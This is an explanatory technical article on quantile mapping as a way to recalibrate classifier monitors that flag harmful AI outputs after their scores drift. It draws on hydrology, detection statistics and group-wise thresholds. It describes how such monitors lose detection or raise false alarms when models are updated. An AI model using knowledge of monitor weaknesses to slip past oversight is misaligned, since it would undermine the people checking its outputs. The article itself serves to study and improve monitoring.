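# Quantile mapping for recalibrating rare-event monitors

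## What is quantile mapping, and how would a monitor use it?

Quantile mapping replaces each value in one set of data with the value of equal rank in another. The median of the first set becomes the median of the second, the value that exceeds 90% of the first set becomes the value that exceeds 90% of the second, and so on. Hydrologists and climate scientists use it to correct systematic errors in simulated rainfall, temperature and river flow. It works on any list of numbers, including the scores that an automatic classifier assigns to an AI system's outputs to flag the few that are harmful.

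The classifier's scores tend to shift after deployment, but the alarm threshold stays fixed. Quantile mapping is an easy way to realign the two because it needs no new examples labelled by people as harmful or harmless. Whether it also catches more harmful outputs, and how many more false alarms it raises, depends on what the mapping matches and how one counts false alarms.

### A correction from hydrology

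Wood, Maurer and colleagues (2002), in *Long-range experimental hydrologic forecasting for the eastern United States*, wanted to drive a river model with forecasts from a global climate model, but its monthly rainfall and temperature had large regional errors. They reasoned that the forecasts might still be useful when compared with the climate model's own past output. So they found each forecast's percentile among 210 values that the model had simulated for the same month, and replaced the forecast with the value at that percentile of the observed record.

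*Evaluation of bias-correction methods for ensemble streamflow volume forecasts* (Hashino, Bradley and Schwartz, 2007) tried the same idea on the Des Moines River in Iowa, where simulated flows were on average 43% too high in September and 20% too low in June. The method has since spread and now has several names. *Evaluating skills and issues of quantile-based bias adjustment for climate change scenarios* (Lehner, Nadeem and Formayer, 2023) lists "distribution mapping" and "quantile–quantile mapping" among others. Climate researchers mainly use it to prepare model output for impact studies, because crop and flood models need daily weather that resembles the local record. The Swedish climate service adjusts its regional projections this way, as Berg, Bosshard and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust handling of extremes in quantile mapping*.

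In image processing, the same operation is called histogram matching. It replaces each brightness level in one picture with the level of equal rank in another, so that photographs taken in different light become comparable. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) applied the operation to a classifier's scores in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, mapping a breast-screening model's scores from new scanners onto its scores from a familiar scanner.

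### Monitors, scores and drift

A monitor is a classifier that scores each output of an AI system, or each prompt a user sends to it, and flags those whose scores reach a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study a common kind called an activation probe, a small linear classifier that computes its score from the numbers a language model produces internally while processing a prompt. They set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts reach it. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. The reference distribution consists of the scores an operator records while validating the monitor and choosing its threshold.

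Then something changes, often the underlying language model. In Shire and Kim's largest case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%, with the probe and threshold unchanged. Another Mistral update lowered the scores, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. In both cases the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but its scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold.

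Retraining the monitor itself has a similar effect. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes how security teams continuously retrain detectors to keep up with attackers, and each new version breaks the thresholds that other systems had set on the old scores. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) notes that after retraining, a rare-event forecast of 0.02 need not mean what it meant before. The inputs can also change, as new users arrive or attackers switch methods. Any difference between the data the operator used to validate the monitor and the data it receives in use counts as distribution shift.

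### The mapping by hand

The formula needs two definitions. The cumulative distribution function F(x) of a set of values is the share of them at or below x. The quantile function F⁻¹(p) runs the other way: it gives the smallest value at which that share reaches p. Quantile mapping chains them together:

x′ = F_target⁻¹(F_source(x))

The source is the distribution to correct, and the target is the distribution it should resemble. For a drifted monitor, the source is a sample of scores from deployment and the target is the reference distribution. The inner function turns a score into a rank, and the outer function turns that rank into a score on the old scale.

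Take ten invented scores from each period, sorted, and a threshold of 0.60.

| Rank | Deployment score | Reference score of equal rank | Flag before mapping | Flag after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.12 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.24 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.33 | no | no |
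| 8 | 0.30 | 0.45 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.62 | no | yes |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.88 | yes | yes |

At validation the monitor flagged two cases in ten. In deployment the scores are lower, and only one in ten reaches the 0.60 threshold. Nine of the ten deployment scores are at or below 0.41, so F_source(0.41) = 0.9. The smallest reference score with at least nine-tenths of the reference scores at or below it is 0.62, so 0.41 becomes 0.62 and the monitor flags it. A new score that falls between two deployment scores is interpolated. For example, 0.35 is 5/11 of the way from 0.30 to 0.41, so it maps to the point 5/11 of the way from 0.45 to 0.62, which is about 0.53 and still a pass.

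This is the empirical form of quantile mapping. Hashino and colleagues paired sorted lists this way and interpolated between the pairs. With more data, a summary of each list is enough. Bailey, Nychka and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Quantile Mapping to Bias Correct Solar Radiation Data*, reduced each distribution to 99 evenly spaced quantiles and interpolated linearly between them.

The parametric form starts by fitting a standard curve, such as a normal or gamma distribution, to each set, and then maps one curve onto the other. With two normal curves the formula shrinks to a shift and a stretch:

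x′ = mean_target + (x − mean_source) × (sd_target / sd_source)

In the example, the deployment scores have a mean of 0.202 and a standard deviation of 0.206, compared with 0.296 and 0.265 for the reference scores. The score 0.41 now becomes 0.56 instead of 0.62, so the recovered flag is lost again. A normal curve fits the scores badly because most are near zero and a few are much higher, and in this case the poor fit affects scores right at the threshold.

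Climate scientists have not settled which form is better. The empirical form is more common in Lehner and colleagues' review, and several comparisons favour it, including *Downscaling RCM precipitation to the station scale using statistical transformations* (Gudmundsson, Bremnes and colleagues, 2012). However, it depends more heavily on the particular data in the calibration period. Some researchers prefer a fitted curve for extremes, because the largest value in any record depends partly on chance.

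An empirical map also needs a rule for values beyond its calibration data. Bailey and colleagues extend a straight line. *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta, 2026), which corrects rainfall predictions for West Africa, sets everything above the predicted 99th percentile to the observed 99th percentile. That rule worked best in the paper's cross-validation. A monitor using the same rule would flag nothing if its threshold were above the 99th percentile of the reference scores, because no mapped score could reach the threshold.

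### Moving the threshold instead

An operator can get the same decisions without touching a single score. The alternative is to find the threshold's rank in the reference distribution and move the threshold to that rank among the deployment scores:

T_new = F_source⁻¹(F_target(T))

In the example, 0.60 lies 15/17 of the way from 0.45 to 0.62. The same fraction of the way from 0.30 to 0.41 is about 0.397. Raw scores of 0.41 and 0.70 reach that new threshold and 0.35 does not, exactly as with the mapped scores. The two routes agree in general because the map is increasing: a mapped score reaches T precisely when the raw score reaches T_new. (Tied scores need some care, since a tie can straddle the threshold.)

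Shire and Kim call the second route quantile transfer. They score 1,000 unlabelled prompts before and after the update, find the old threshold's rank among the old scores, and set the new threshold at the same rank among the new ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that sort web requests for closer inspection, illustrates why the routes coincide. It passes each model's scores through an increasing curve and sets thresholds at a quantile of the scores of harmless requests. The decisions then depend only on the order of the scores, so the curve changed none of them, except for one model whose scores it flattened to a constant. For the same reason, an increasing map leaves the ROC curve, defined below, unchanged.

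For one monitor with one threshold, quantile mapping is a way of choosing a new threshold. Mapping the whole scale is worthwhile when several systems use the same score. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration* gives the example of a detector whose users block at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raise an alert at 1% and escalate at 10%. One map can serve all three cut-offs, so users don't have to change their settings at every release.

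### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every decision of a monitor falls into one of four boxes. Meteorologists and machine-learning researchers fill in the same table under different names.

| | Real event | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Hit (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Passed** | Miss (false negative) | Correct pass (true negative; in meteorology, correct negative) |

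We write h, m, f and c for the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes. The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | In meteorology | In machine learning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | h / (h + m) | Probability of detection (POD) | Recall, sensitivity, true-positive rate |
| False-positive rate | f / (f + c) | False alarm rate, probability of false detection | False-positive rate, 1 − specificity |
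| False alarm ratio (FAR) | f / (h + f) | False alarm ratio | 1 − precision |
| Critical success index (CSI) | h / (h + m + f) | CSI, threat score | Jaccard index |
| Base rate | (h + m) / all cases | Observed frequency | Prevalence |
| Flag rate | (h + f) / all cases | Forecast frequency | Share predicted positive |

People have long confused the false alarm *rate* with the false alarm *ratio*. The rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, and the ratio is the share of flags that are false alarms. The two can differ enormously when events are rare.

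Each threshold gives the monitor a detection rate and a false-positive rate, and this pair is its operating point. The ROC curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the monitor ranks real events above harmless cases, regardless of the threshold chosen.

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. It catches 70% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest. That makes 70 hits and 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 1%. Any monitor for rare events has this problem, because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones.

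A promise of "no added false alarms" could then mean no increase in the number of false alarms, the false-positive rate or the false alarm ratio. The next table starts from this monitor and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False-positive rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 30 | 999 | 1.00% | 93.5% |
| Lower threshold | 80 | 20 | 1,142 | 1.14% | 93.5% |
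| Twice the traffic | 140 | 60 | 1,998 | 1.00% | 93.5% |
| Harmful outputs ten times as common | 700 | 300 | 990 | 1.00% | 58.6% |

Lowering the threshold catches ten more harmful outputs without changing the false alarm ratio, but reviewers have to read 143 more harmless ones. Reporting only the ratio would make it seem that detection had improved with no downside. Doubling the traffic doubles the reviewers' workload even though the monitor's quality hasn't changed. When harmful outputs become more common, the ratio improves sharply even though the monitor treats each kind of output as before.

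For a monitor, the false-positive rate is usually the fairest basis for comparison because its formula doesn't include traffic volume or the base rate. A team with a fixed number of reviewers may care more about the number of false positives. Reviewers can use the false alarm ratio to judge how much to trust a flag, but the ratio can change even when the monitor doesn't.

### Matching to observed events and matching to other scores

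Quantile mapping uses the same formula for monitors as for rainfall, but it maps to a different target, so the encouraging results in the rainfall literature may not carry over to monitors.

Rainfall models predict amounts in millimetres, and gauges and satellites measure rain in the same unit, so the observed record can serve as the target. Sagna and colleagues count how often rain exceeds 20 mm in a day, taking each grid cell on each day as one case. In the satellite data, the share was 6.2%. Their neural network predicted such rain in only 4.1% of cases before mapping and 6.6% after. The slight overshoot is what one would expect of a map fitted on two rainy seasons and tested on the four that followed.

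If that match were exact, h + f would equal h + m, so false alarms would equal misses and the detection rate would equal the precision. The match would also limit false alarms to the number of observed events, so a region with 100 days of heavy rain could have at most 100 false alarms.

A monitor has no such record to map onto, because an output is either harmful or not, and no instrument measures a "true score" of 0.62. The operator instead maps the monitor's new scores onto its old ones, which restores the old flag rate. In the example above, that means 1,069 flags for 100 real events. If the monitor raised ten false alarms per real event at validation, a perfect mapping restores a flag rate that allows ten again. An operator who knew the base rate could imitate the hydrologists and flag just 100 outputs, but operators monitoring for rare harms often accept many false alarms on purpose,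 because a missed event is worse than a false alarm.

The flag rate also reveals very little about detection. It is a weighted average:

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

*Seeing the Options* (2026) uses this identity for a model that abstains when none of its options fits, and sets the abstention threshold at a quantile of unlabelled cases. With a base rate of 0.1%, a flag rate of 1.069% is consistent with both the monitor that catches 70% of harmful outputs at a false-positive rate of 1.00% and one that catches 20% at a false-positive rate of 1.05%. As long as harmful outputs stay rare, harmless outputs make up nearly all the flags, so matching the flag rate roughly fixes the false-positive rate but barely constrains the detection rate.

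Operators with a trusted set of harmless prompts can use the mapping to restore the false-positive rate instead of the flag rate. They score the same prompts before and after an update and compute both distributions from those scores alone, so the share above the threshold is the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim test this kind of repair alongside quantile transfer, and *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration* likewise fits its correction on harmless cases only. The calculation uses no harmful outputs, so the detection rate still depends on where their scores fall relative to the new threshold.

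## Can remapping scores raise detection without adding false alarms?

Applying one increasing map to all of a monitor's scores cannot raise detection without adding false alarms. The map may restore an operating point that the monitor lost through drift, but moving the threshold would reach the same point. If the monitor covers several groups of outputs whose scores run at different levels, giving each group its own map can catch more harmful outputs for the same number of false alarms, but it can also catch fewer.

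### One map for all scores

Let g be a strictly increasing map, x a raw score and t a threshold on the mapped scale. The proof takes two lines:

g(x) ≥ t exactly when x ≥ g⁻¹(t)

P(g(x) ≥ t | harmful) = P(x ≥ g⁻¹(t) | harmful), and likewise for harmless outputs

The first line holds because an increasing function and its inverse both preserve the direction of an inequality. The second follows because both thresholds flag the same outputs. Every threshold on the mapped scores therefore matches one on the raw scores with the same detection and false-positive rates, so the two ROC curves are identical. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives this argument and extends it to precision, which depends only on those two rates and the base rate.

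An increasing map also leaves the AUC unchanged. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and the map never changes which of two outputs scores higher. *proxymate* (2026) concludes that if a score ranks cases badly, the remedy is retraining, new features or a different model, because adjusting the scores can't restore the missing information.

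Remapping can only move the monitor along its existing ROC curve. A lower threshold flags everything the higher one flagged, plus more, so neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate can fall.

Even that movement happens only because the operator keeps the old threshold when quantile mapping changes a drifted monitor's scores. *What Remains OOD?* (2026), a benchmark for models that recognise concepts in images, includes a proof that if the operator instead sets the threshold on the transformed scores, every decision stays the same.

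If a map has a flat stretch, it gives a range of raw scores the same value, which removes the thresholds inside that range. Sagna and colleagues' rule for extreme rainfall does this to everything above the 99th percentile. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), which deals with threat scores in cybersecurity, notes that such a map can change the ROC curve and the AUC. But each threshold on the mapped scores still selects the same outputs as some threshold on the raw scores.

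### Turning scores into probabilities

Machine-learning researchers usually use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean making scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Unlike quantile mapping, the standard methods for this learn from labeled cases.

| Method | Map from score s to probability | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)), with A and B chosen to make the observed labels as likely as possible | Preserves it, provided A is negative |
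| Temperature scaling | With two classes, 1 / (1 + exp(−βs)), where s is the model's log-odds and β > 0 | Preserves it |
| Isotonic regression | The non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared distance from the labels (0 or 1) | Preserves it except for ties |

All three are monotone, so the proof applies to them as well. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to a 1958 test of whether probabilities vary too much or too little. The method became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this one-parameter fix often worked better than more elaborate ones. With two classes, it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would make the same decisions before and after.

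Isotonic regression can change the AUC slightly because it creates ties. The scikit-learn documentation page *Probability calibration* recommends Platt scaling to anyone who strictly wants to keep the ranking. Gneiting and Vogel's *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) includes a toy data set of twelve cases, six of them events. One event has a lower score than five of the six non-events, and isotonic regression merges it with the five cases just above it. The AUC counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so it rises from 0.78 to 0.81, at least on the twelve cases used for the fit. But no threshold can separate the merged cases any more, so the monitor gains no new operating point.

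In practice, calibration changes AUC very little. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five calibration methods to 21 classifiers. The best method reduced log-loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by 14% on average. No method changed the average AUC by as much as one percentage point, and only one raised it, by 0.06%. Even these small AUC differences may not come from the maps, because some of each classifier's training data was set aside to fit the calibrator.

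A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for detection. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that scores every output 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, use a constant predictor like this to distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions explain. A one-to-one map of the scores doesn't change sharpness. The usual correction for a changed base rate is also strictly increasing, as Tasche (2025) notes in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, so it can't improve the ranking of outputs.

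### The best that any rule can do with one score

Increasing maps are only one kind of map, and a stranger one might do better. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, settles when that is possible. It uses the likelihood ratio

LR(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of the score among harmful and harmless outputs. A likelihood ratio of 10 means that the score is ten times as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones. According to the lemma, among all rules whose false-positive rate stays within a given limit, none detects more than the rule that flags the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios. (If many outputs share the same ratio, the rule may have to flag some of them at random to use up the limit exactly.)

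If a monitor's likelihood ratio rises with its score, an ordinary threshold already gives the highest detection rate possible at a given false-alarm rate. Remapping the scores cannot improve on that without further information.

Reordering some scores can raise detection without adding false alarms. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) gives an example in which harmless scores are spread evenly from 0 to 3. Of the harmful scores, 1/18 lie below 1, 10/18 between 1 and 2, and 7/18 above 2. Flagging everything above 2 catches 39% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 33%. Flagging scores between 1 and 2 instead catches 56% at the same false-positive rate. Quantile mapping never makes this change because it keeps every score's rank. An operator would also need labelled harmful cases to find out that flagging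 the middle interval works better.

Gneiting and Vogel point out that if harmful and harmless scores are both normally distributed, the ROC curve is concave only when the two distributions have the same spread. If harmful scores vary more, an extremely low score is also a sign of harm, but a threshold that flags only high scores will miss it.

### The price of one more detection

Since more detection normally means more false alarms, an operator needs to know how many. Suppose a monitor checks N outputs with base rate π, and the operator lowers the threshold from t by a tiny amount d. The monitor now also flags about Nπf₁(t)d harmful outputs and N(1 − π)f₀(t)d harmless ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the price:

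extra false alarms per extra hit = ((1 − π) / π) / LR(t)

The numerator is the number of harmless outputs for each harmful one, which is 999 at a base rate of 0.1%. The denominator measures how strongly a score at the threshold indicates harm. Gneiting and Vogel show that it equals the slope of the ROC curve at that point, so each extra detection adds more false alarms as the curve flattens.

In this example, a monitor scores a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Scores are normally distributed within each group, with mean 0 for harmless outputs, mean 2 for harmful outputs, and standard deviation 1 for both. The likelihood ratio at threshold t is exp(2t − 2). The monitor's AUC is 0.92, which is in the range Gneiting and Vogel propose to call "strong".

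| False-positive rate | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Price of the next hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 43 | 100 | 230 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 138 | 999 | 65 | 15 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 372 | 9,990 | 14 | 70 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 639 | 49,950 | 3.6 | 275 |

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increases detection from about 14% to 37%. This adds 234 hits and 8,991 false alarms, an average of about 38 false alarms per extra hit. The number rises from 15 for the first extra hit to 70 for the last.

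Probability calibration shows how many false alarms each additional detection brings, although it does not improve the monitor itself. If an output right at the threshold is harmful with probability p, the next detection comes with (1 − p) / p false alarms on average. An operator willing to read 20 harmless outputs to find one more harmful one should therefore flag everything with a probability of at least 1/21, or 4.8%. In the example, that means a raw threshold of 2.96 and a detection rate of 17%.

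The number of false alarms that come with each extra hit also explains how an increasing map can improve a summary measure without changing the ranking. The critical success index (CSI) rises whenever the next hit adds fewer than 1/CSI false alarms. At a CSI of 0.25, an extra hit that brings three false alarms raises the index, and one that brings five lowers it. A higher CSI after mapping may therefore mean only that the old threshold was a poor choice for that index.

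### A separate map for each group

The proof assumes that every output goes through the same map. Many monitors serve several products, languages or customer groups. Scores can be higher for one than for another for reasons unrelated to harm, so knowing the group adds information that the raw score lacks.

Suppose two equally large products, A and B, have the same low rate of harmful outputs. Product A's scores are the same as in the previous example. Product B's scores are all 1 unit higher, so its harmless scores centre on 1 and its harmful scores on 3. The operator allows an overall false-positive rate of 1%.

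| | False-positive rate in A | Detection in A | False-positive rate in B | Detection in B | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold (3.08) | 0.10% | 14% | 1.9% | 47% | 31% |
| Separate maps | 1.0% | 37% | 1.0% | 37% | 37% |

Using a separate map for each product catches a fifth more harmful outputs without adding false alarms. The formula for false alarms per additional hit explains the gain. With a base rate of 0.1% in both products, catching one more harmful output at the shared threshold adds 16 false alarms in A and 116 in B. Raising B's threshold enough to lose one hit removes 116 false alarms, and lowering A's threshold until it adds that many back gains about seven hits. Further shifts keep increasing total hits until one more hit adds the same number of false alarms in both products.

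Within each product, the order of outputs and the ROC curve are unchanged. But an output that scores 2.5 in A now ranks above one that scores 3.0 in B, a reversal that no single increasing map could produce.

The gain depends on both products having the same rate of harmful outputs. Separate maps give each product a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 37%, regardless of how the harmful outputs are divided between them. The shared threshold flags B's outputs more readily than A's, which is an advantage if most harmful outputs come from B.

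| Harmful rate in B compared with A | Shared threshold | Separate maps | Best possible pair of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 17% | 37% | 44% |
| Equal | 31% | 37% | 37% |
| 2.4 times | 37% | 37% | 39% |
| 9 times | 44% | 37% | 44% |

The figures are overall detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. Separate maps detect less than a shared raw threshold once B's harmful rate exceeds about 2.4 times A's. At 7.4 times, the shared threshold is exactly optimal, because detecting one more harmful case adds the same number of false positives in either product. At nine times, the separate maps catch 37% and the shared threshold catches 44%. By then the higher scores in B are roughly what a good monitor should produce, and the maps wrongly remove them.

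Psychologists have argued about the same problem in dementia screening for decades. Healthy older people do worse on screening tests than healthy younger people, so clinicians often compare each patient with unimpaired people of the same age. A common correction subtracts that group's mean from the patient's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, much like parametric quantile mapping done separately for each age group. But dementia is also more common in old age, and the correction discards the information that age gives about a patient's risk.

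González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni (2026), in *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores*, work out when demographic correction reduces detection. They assume that a worse score never makes impairment less likely within a group, and that the correction gives healthy people in every group the same score distribution. Under these assumptions, raw scores detect at least as many impaired people as corrected scores at the same false-positive rate if the groups with more false positives under the raw threshold are also the groups where a person at that threshold is more likely to be impaired. A second theorem gives a mirror-image condition under which corrected scores do at least as well as raw ones.

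The two theorems give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. For these two products, the second theorem guarantees that separate maps do no worse than a shared threshold as long as B's harmful rate is no higher than A's. The first guarantees that the shared threshold does no worse than separate maps when B's rate is at least 7.4 times A's. Between those limits, an operator has to calculate which is better, and the answer changes from separate maps to the shared threshold at 2.4 times.

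González-Pérez and colleagues found some evidence that raw scores work better than age-corrected ones, but it was weaker at the strict thresholds that matter for monitors. Their data came from 1,317 people who took a common memory and reasoning test, about 28% of whom had cognitive impairment. Raw scores did better at two cut-offs, with false-positive rates of 21% and 51%. Results were inconclusive at the three stricter cut-offs, with false-positive rates between 1.5% and 10%. A further analysis that assumed normally distributed scores favoured raw scores at every false-positive rate.

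An operator who has labels can avoid the dilemma by calibrating each group's scores to its own probabilities of harm. These probabilities reflect how often harm occurs in each group, so a riskier group keeps its higher scores. Durfee, Gupta and Basu (2022), in *Heterogeneous Calibration*, prove that perfect calibration within each group gives the highest AUC that any combination of score and group can reach. They tested this by splitting five data sets into groups with a decision tree and applying Platt scaling to each group. The AUC of their best neural networks rose by 0.1% to 2.2% of its original value.

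That approach is hard to copy when harms are rare. The five data sets had roughly 30,000 to 100,000 labelled cases each. At a base rate of 0.1%, that many monitored outputs would include only 30 to 100 harmful ones, split among all the groups. Group-wise quantile mapping needs no labels, but it gives every group the same flag rate and so assumes they are all equally risky.

Some operators may still want equal treatment. Under the shared threshold, a harmless output in product B is about 18 times as likely to trigger a false alarm as one in product A, and B's users might reasonably object. González-Pérez and colleagues discuss the same motive in medicine, where test corrections can protect people with little schooling from a false diagnosis. They also caution that equal false-positive rates don't ensure equal detection rates.

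### Fewer false alarms than now, or no more than budgeted?

Whether mapping adds false alarms also depends on the baseline. Comparing the mapped monitor with the drifted monitor as it runs today can give the opposite answer from comparing it with the false-positive rate accepted at validation.

Suppose the operator of the million-output monitor originally set the threshold at 2.33 to allow a false-positive rate of 1%. Later, all scores drift down by 0.76, or up by 0.68, but the threshold stays the same.

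| State of the monitor | False-positive rate | False alarms | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 1% | 9,990 | 372 |
| After drifting down | 0.1% | 999 | 138 |
| After drifting up | 5% | 49,950 | 639 |
| After mapping, in either case | 1% | 9,990 | 372 |

For the monitor that drifted down, mapping recovers 234 hits and stays within the original budget, but reviewers will see ten times as many false alarms as they did the day before. For the monitor that drifted up, mapping removes almost 40,000 false alarms but loses 267 hits, so an operator who judged it by detection alone would conclude that it had made the monitor worse.

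The first of Shire and Kim's two Mistral updates raised false alarms, and the second lowered detection. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found that the balance between missed cancers and false alarms shifted when their breast-screening model was used on new scanners, although its AUC stayed the same.

In both rows of the example, the drift moved harmful and harmless scores by the same amount. If drift also brings the two sets of scores closer together, mapping can meet the false-positive budget without restoring detection. For example, if the gap between their averages shrank from 2 to 1.5, a monitor restored to a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 20% of harmful outputs instead of 37%.

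A fair test of a remapped monitor therefore compares it with the unmapped one at the same false-positive rate, by giving the unmapped scores a new threshold. The proof shows that a single increasing map makes no true difference in detection, so any gain in this test comes from ties or chance. Group-wise maps can make a real difference, but measuring it requires enough labelled harmful outputs from each group to show where they are concentrated.

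## What happens to hits and false alarms when rainfall predictions are mapped?

When a model predicts too little heavy rain, quantile mapping raises its predictions, which increases both hits and false alarms. When a model predicts too much, mapping reduces both. The most detailed evidence comes from West Africa, where each extra hit came with about 4.5 extra false alarms.

### Heavy rain in West Africa

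The main neural network that Sagna and colleagues tested, a U-Net, predicts each day's rainfall from humidity, temperature, wind and the height of certain pressure levels. These inputs come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a weather model with observations. The observed rainfall comes from satellites, on grid cells about 11 km wide. The researchers trained the network on the rainy seasons of 2000–2018, fitted the mapping on 2019 and 2020, and tested it on 2021–2024. The test covers 64,600 cells over 612 days, which gives almost 40 million cases, but they are not all independent because neighbouring cells often share the same storm.

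The network's raw predictions were too low by an average of 0.85 mm a day, compared with an observed mean of 4.17 mm. Training mainly penalised absolute error, which a model minimises by predicting the median outcome. Most daily totals are small and a few are very large, so the median is well below the mean. A second penalty, for underestimating heavy rain, offset only part of the resulting bias.

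For rain above 40 mm a day, mapping raised the detection rate (POD) from 0.20 to 0.35 and the false alarm ratio (FAR) from 0.53 to 0.72. The two ratios have different denominators, so the change is easier to see in counts. For every 100 real events, the raw network had 20 hits, which made up 47% of its warnings, so it gave about 43 warnings (20 / 0.47). After mapping, it had 35 hits, which made up 28% of its warnings, so it gave 125 (35 / 0.28).

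| For every 100 real events | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Events predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 20 | 80 | 23 | 43 |
| Mapped | 35 | 65 | 90 | 125 |

Mapping added 15 hits and 67 false alarms, or about 4.5 false alarms per extra hit. The published ratios are rounded to two decimals, so the true figure could be from about 4.2 to 4.9. False alarms quadrupled, and so did the false-positive rate, because the number of cases without heavy rain stayed the same. About 82% of the additional warnings were wrong, compared with 53% of the original ones.

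The mapping overshot, raising the number of predicted events from 0.43 to 1.25 times the actual number. One likely reason is that the network underestimated heavy rain more in the two seasons used to fit the map than in the four test seasons. Its 99th percentile was 65% of the observed one in the fitting seasons and 71% in the test seasons, so the correction was too strong for the test seasons. Even if the number of predicted events had matched the actual number, about 70 of every 100 predictions would have been false alarms and 30 would have been hits, based on interpolating between the two rows of the table.

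At 20 mm a day the trade was milder. Sagna and colleagues give the frequency of such rain and the critical success index (CSI) at this threshold, and the hits follow from those. With N real events and F predicted ones, hits, misses and false alarms add up to N + F − h, so

h = CSI × (N + F) / (1 + CSI)

Mapping raised the detection rate from 0.34 to 0.44, but it also raised the false alarm ratio from 0.49 to 0.58 and the false-positive rate from about 2.1% to 4.1%. Each extra hit came with just under three extra false alarms. These figures are calculated from the frequencies in the first section (6.2% observed, 4.1% predicted before mapping and 6.6% after) and the CSI, which was 0.254 before mapping and 0.273 after.

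The researchers used ERA5's own rainfall estimate as a baseline. It has roughly the right range of intensities but often puts heavy rain in the wrong place, so 71% of its predictions above 40 mm were false alarms even before mapping. Mapping raised its CSI at that threshold from 0.125 to 0.139.

For ERA5 at 20 mm, hits can be worked out for bias correction and spatial disaggregation, a method that originated with Wood and colleagues and is closely related to plain mapping. It maps ERA5 rainfall onto satellite averages and then adds the usual local pattern of rain. Compared with raw ERA5, it raised the detection rate from 0.26 to 0.37 and the false alarm ratio from 0.59 to 0.66, or about three extra false alarms for each extra hit.

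### Why the critical success index can rise while most warnings are wrong

The U-Net's CSI at 40 mm rose from 0.162 to 0.186, although almost three in four of its warnings were now wrong. The definition can be rearranged to show why:

1 / CSI = 1 / detection rate + 1 / precision − 1

Before mapping, the right-hand side is 5.0 + 2.1 − 1 = 6.1. Afterwards it is 2.9 + 3.6 − 1 = 5.4, so the index is higher. The smaller of the two rates has the larger effect on the sum. The raw network had a precision of 0.47 but a detection rate of only 0.20, so better detection could raise the index more than worse precision could lower it.

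The break-even rule from the previous section (1/CSI false alarms per extra hit) gives the same answer.

| Prediction | CSI before | CSI after | False alarms per extra hit | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, above 40 mm | 0.162 | 0.186 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| U-Net, above 20 mm | 0.254 | 0.273 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ERA5, above 20 mm, with spatial disaggregation | 0.188 | 0.215 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

The lower a forecast's CSI, the more false alarms it can add per extra hit and still improve its CSI. At 5 mm, where the U-Net's raw CSI was 0.455, each extra hit offsets only 2.2 false alarms. Mapping lowered the CSI there to 0.439.

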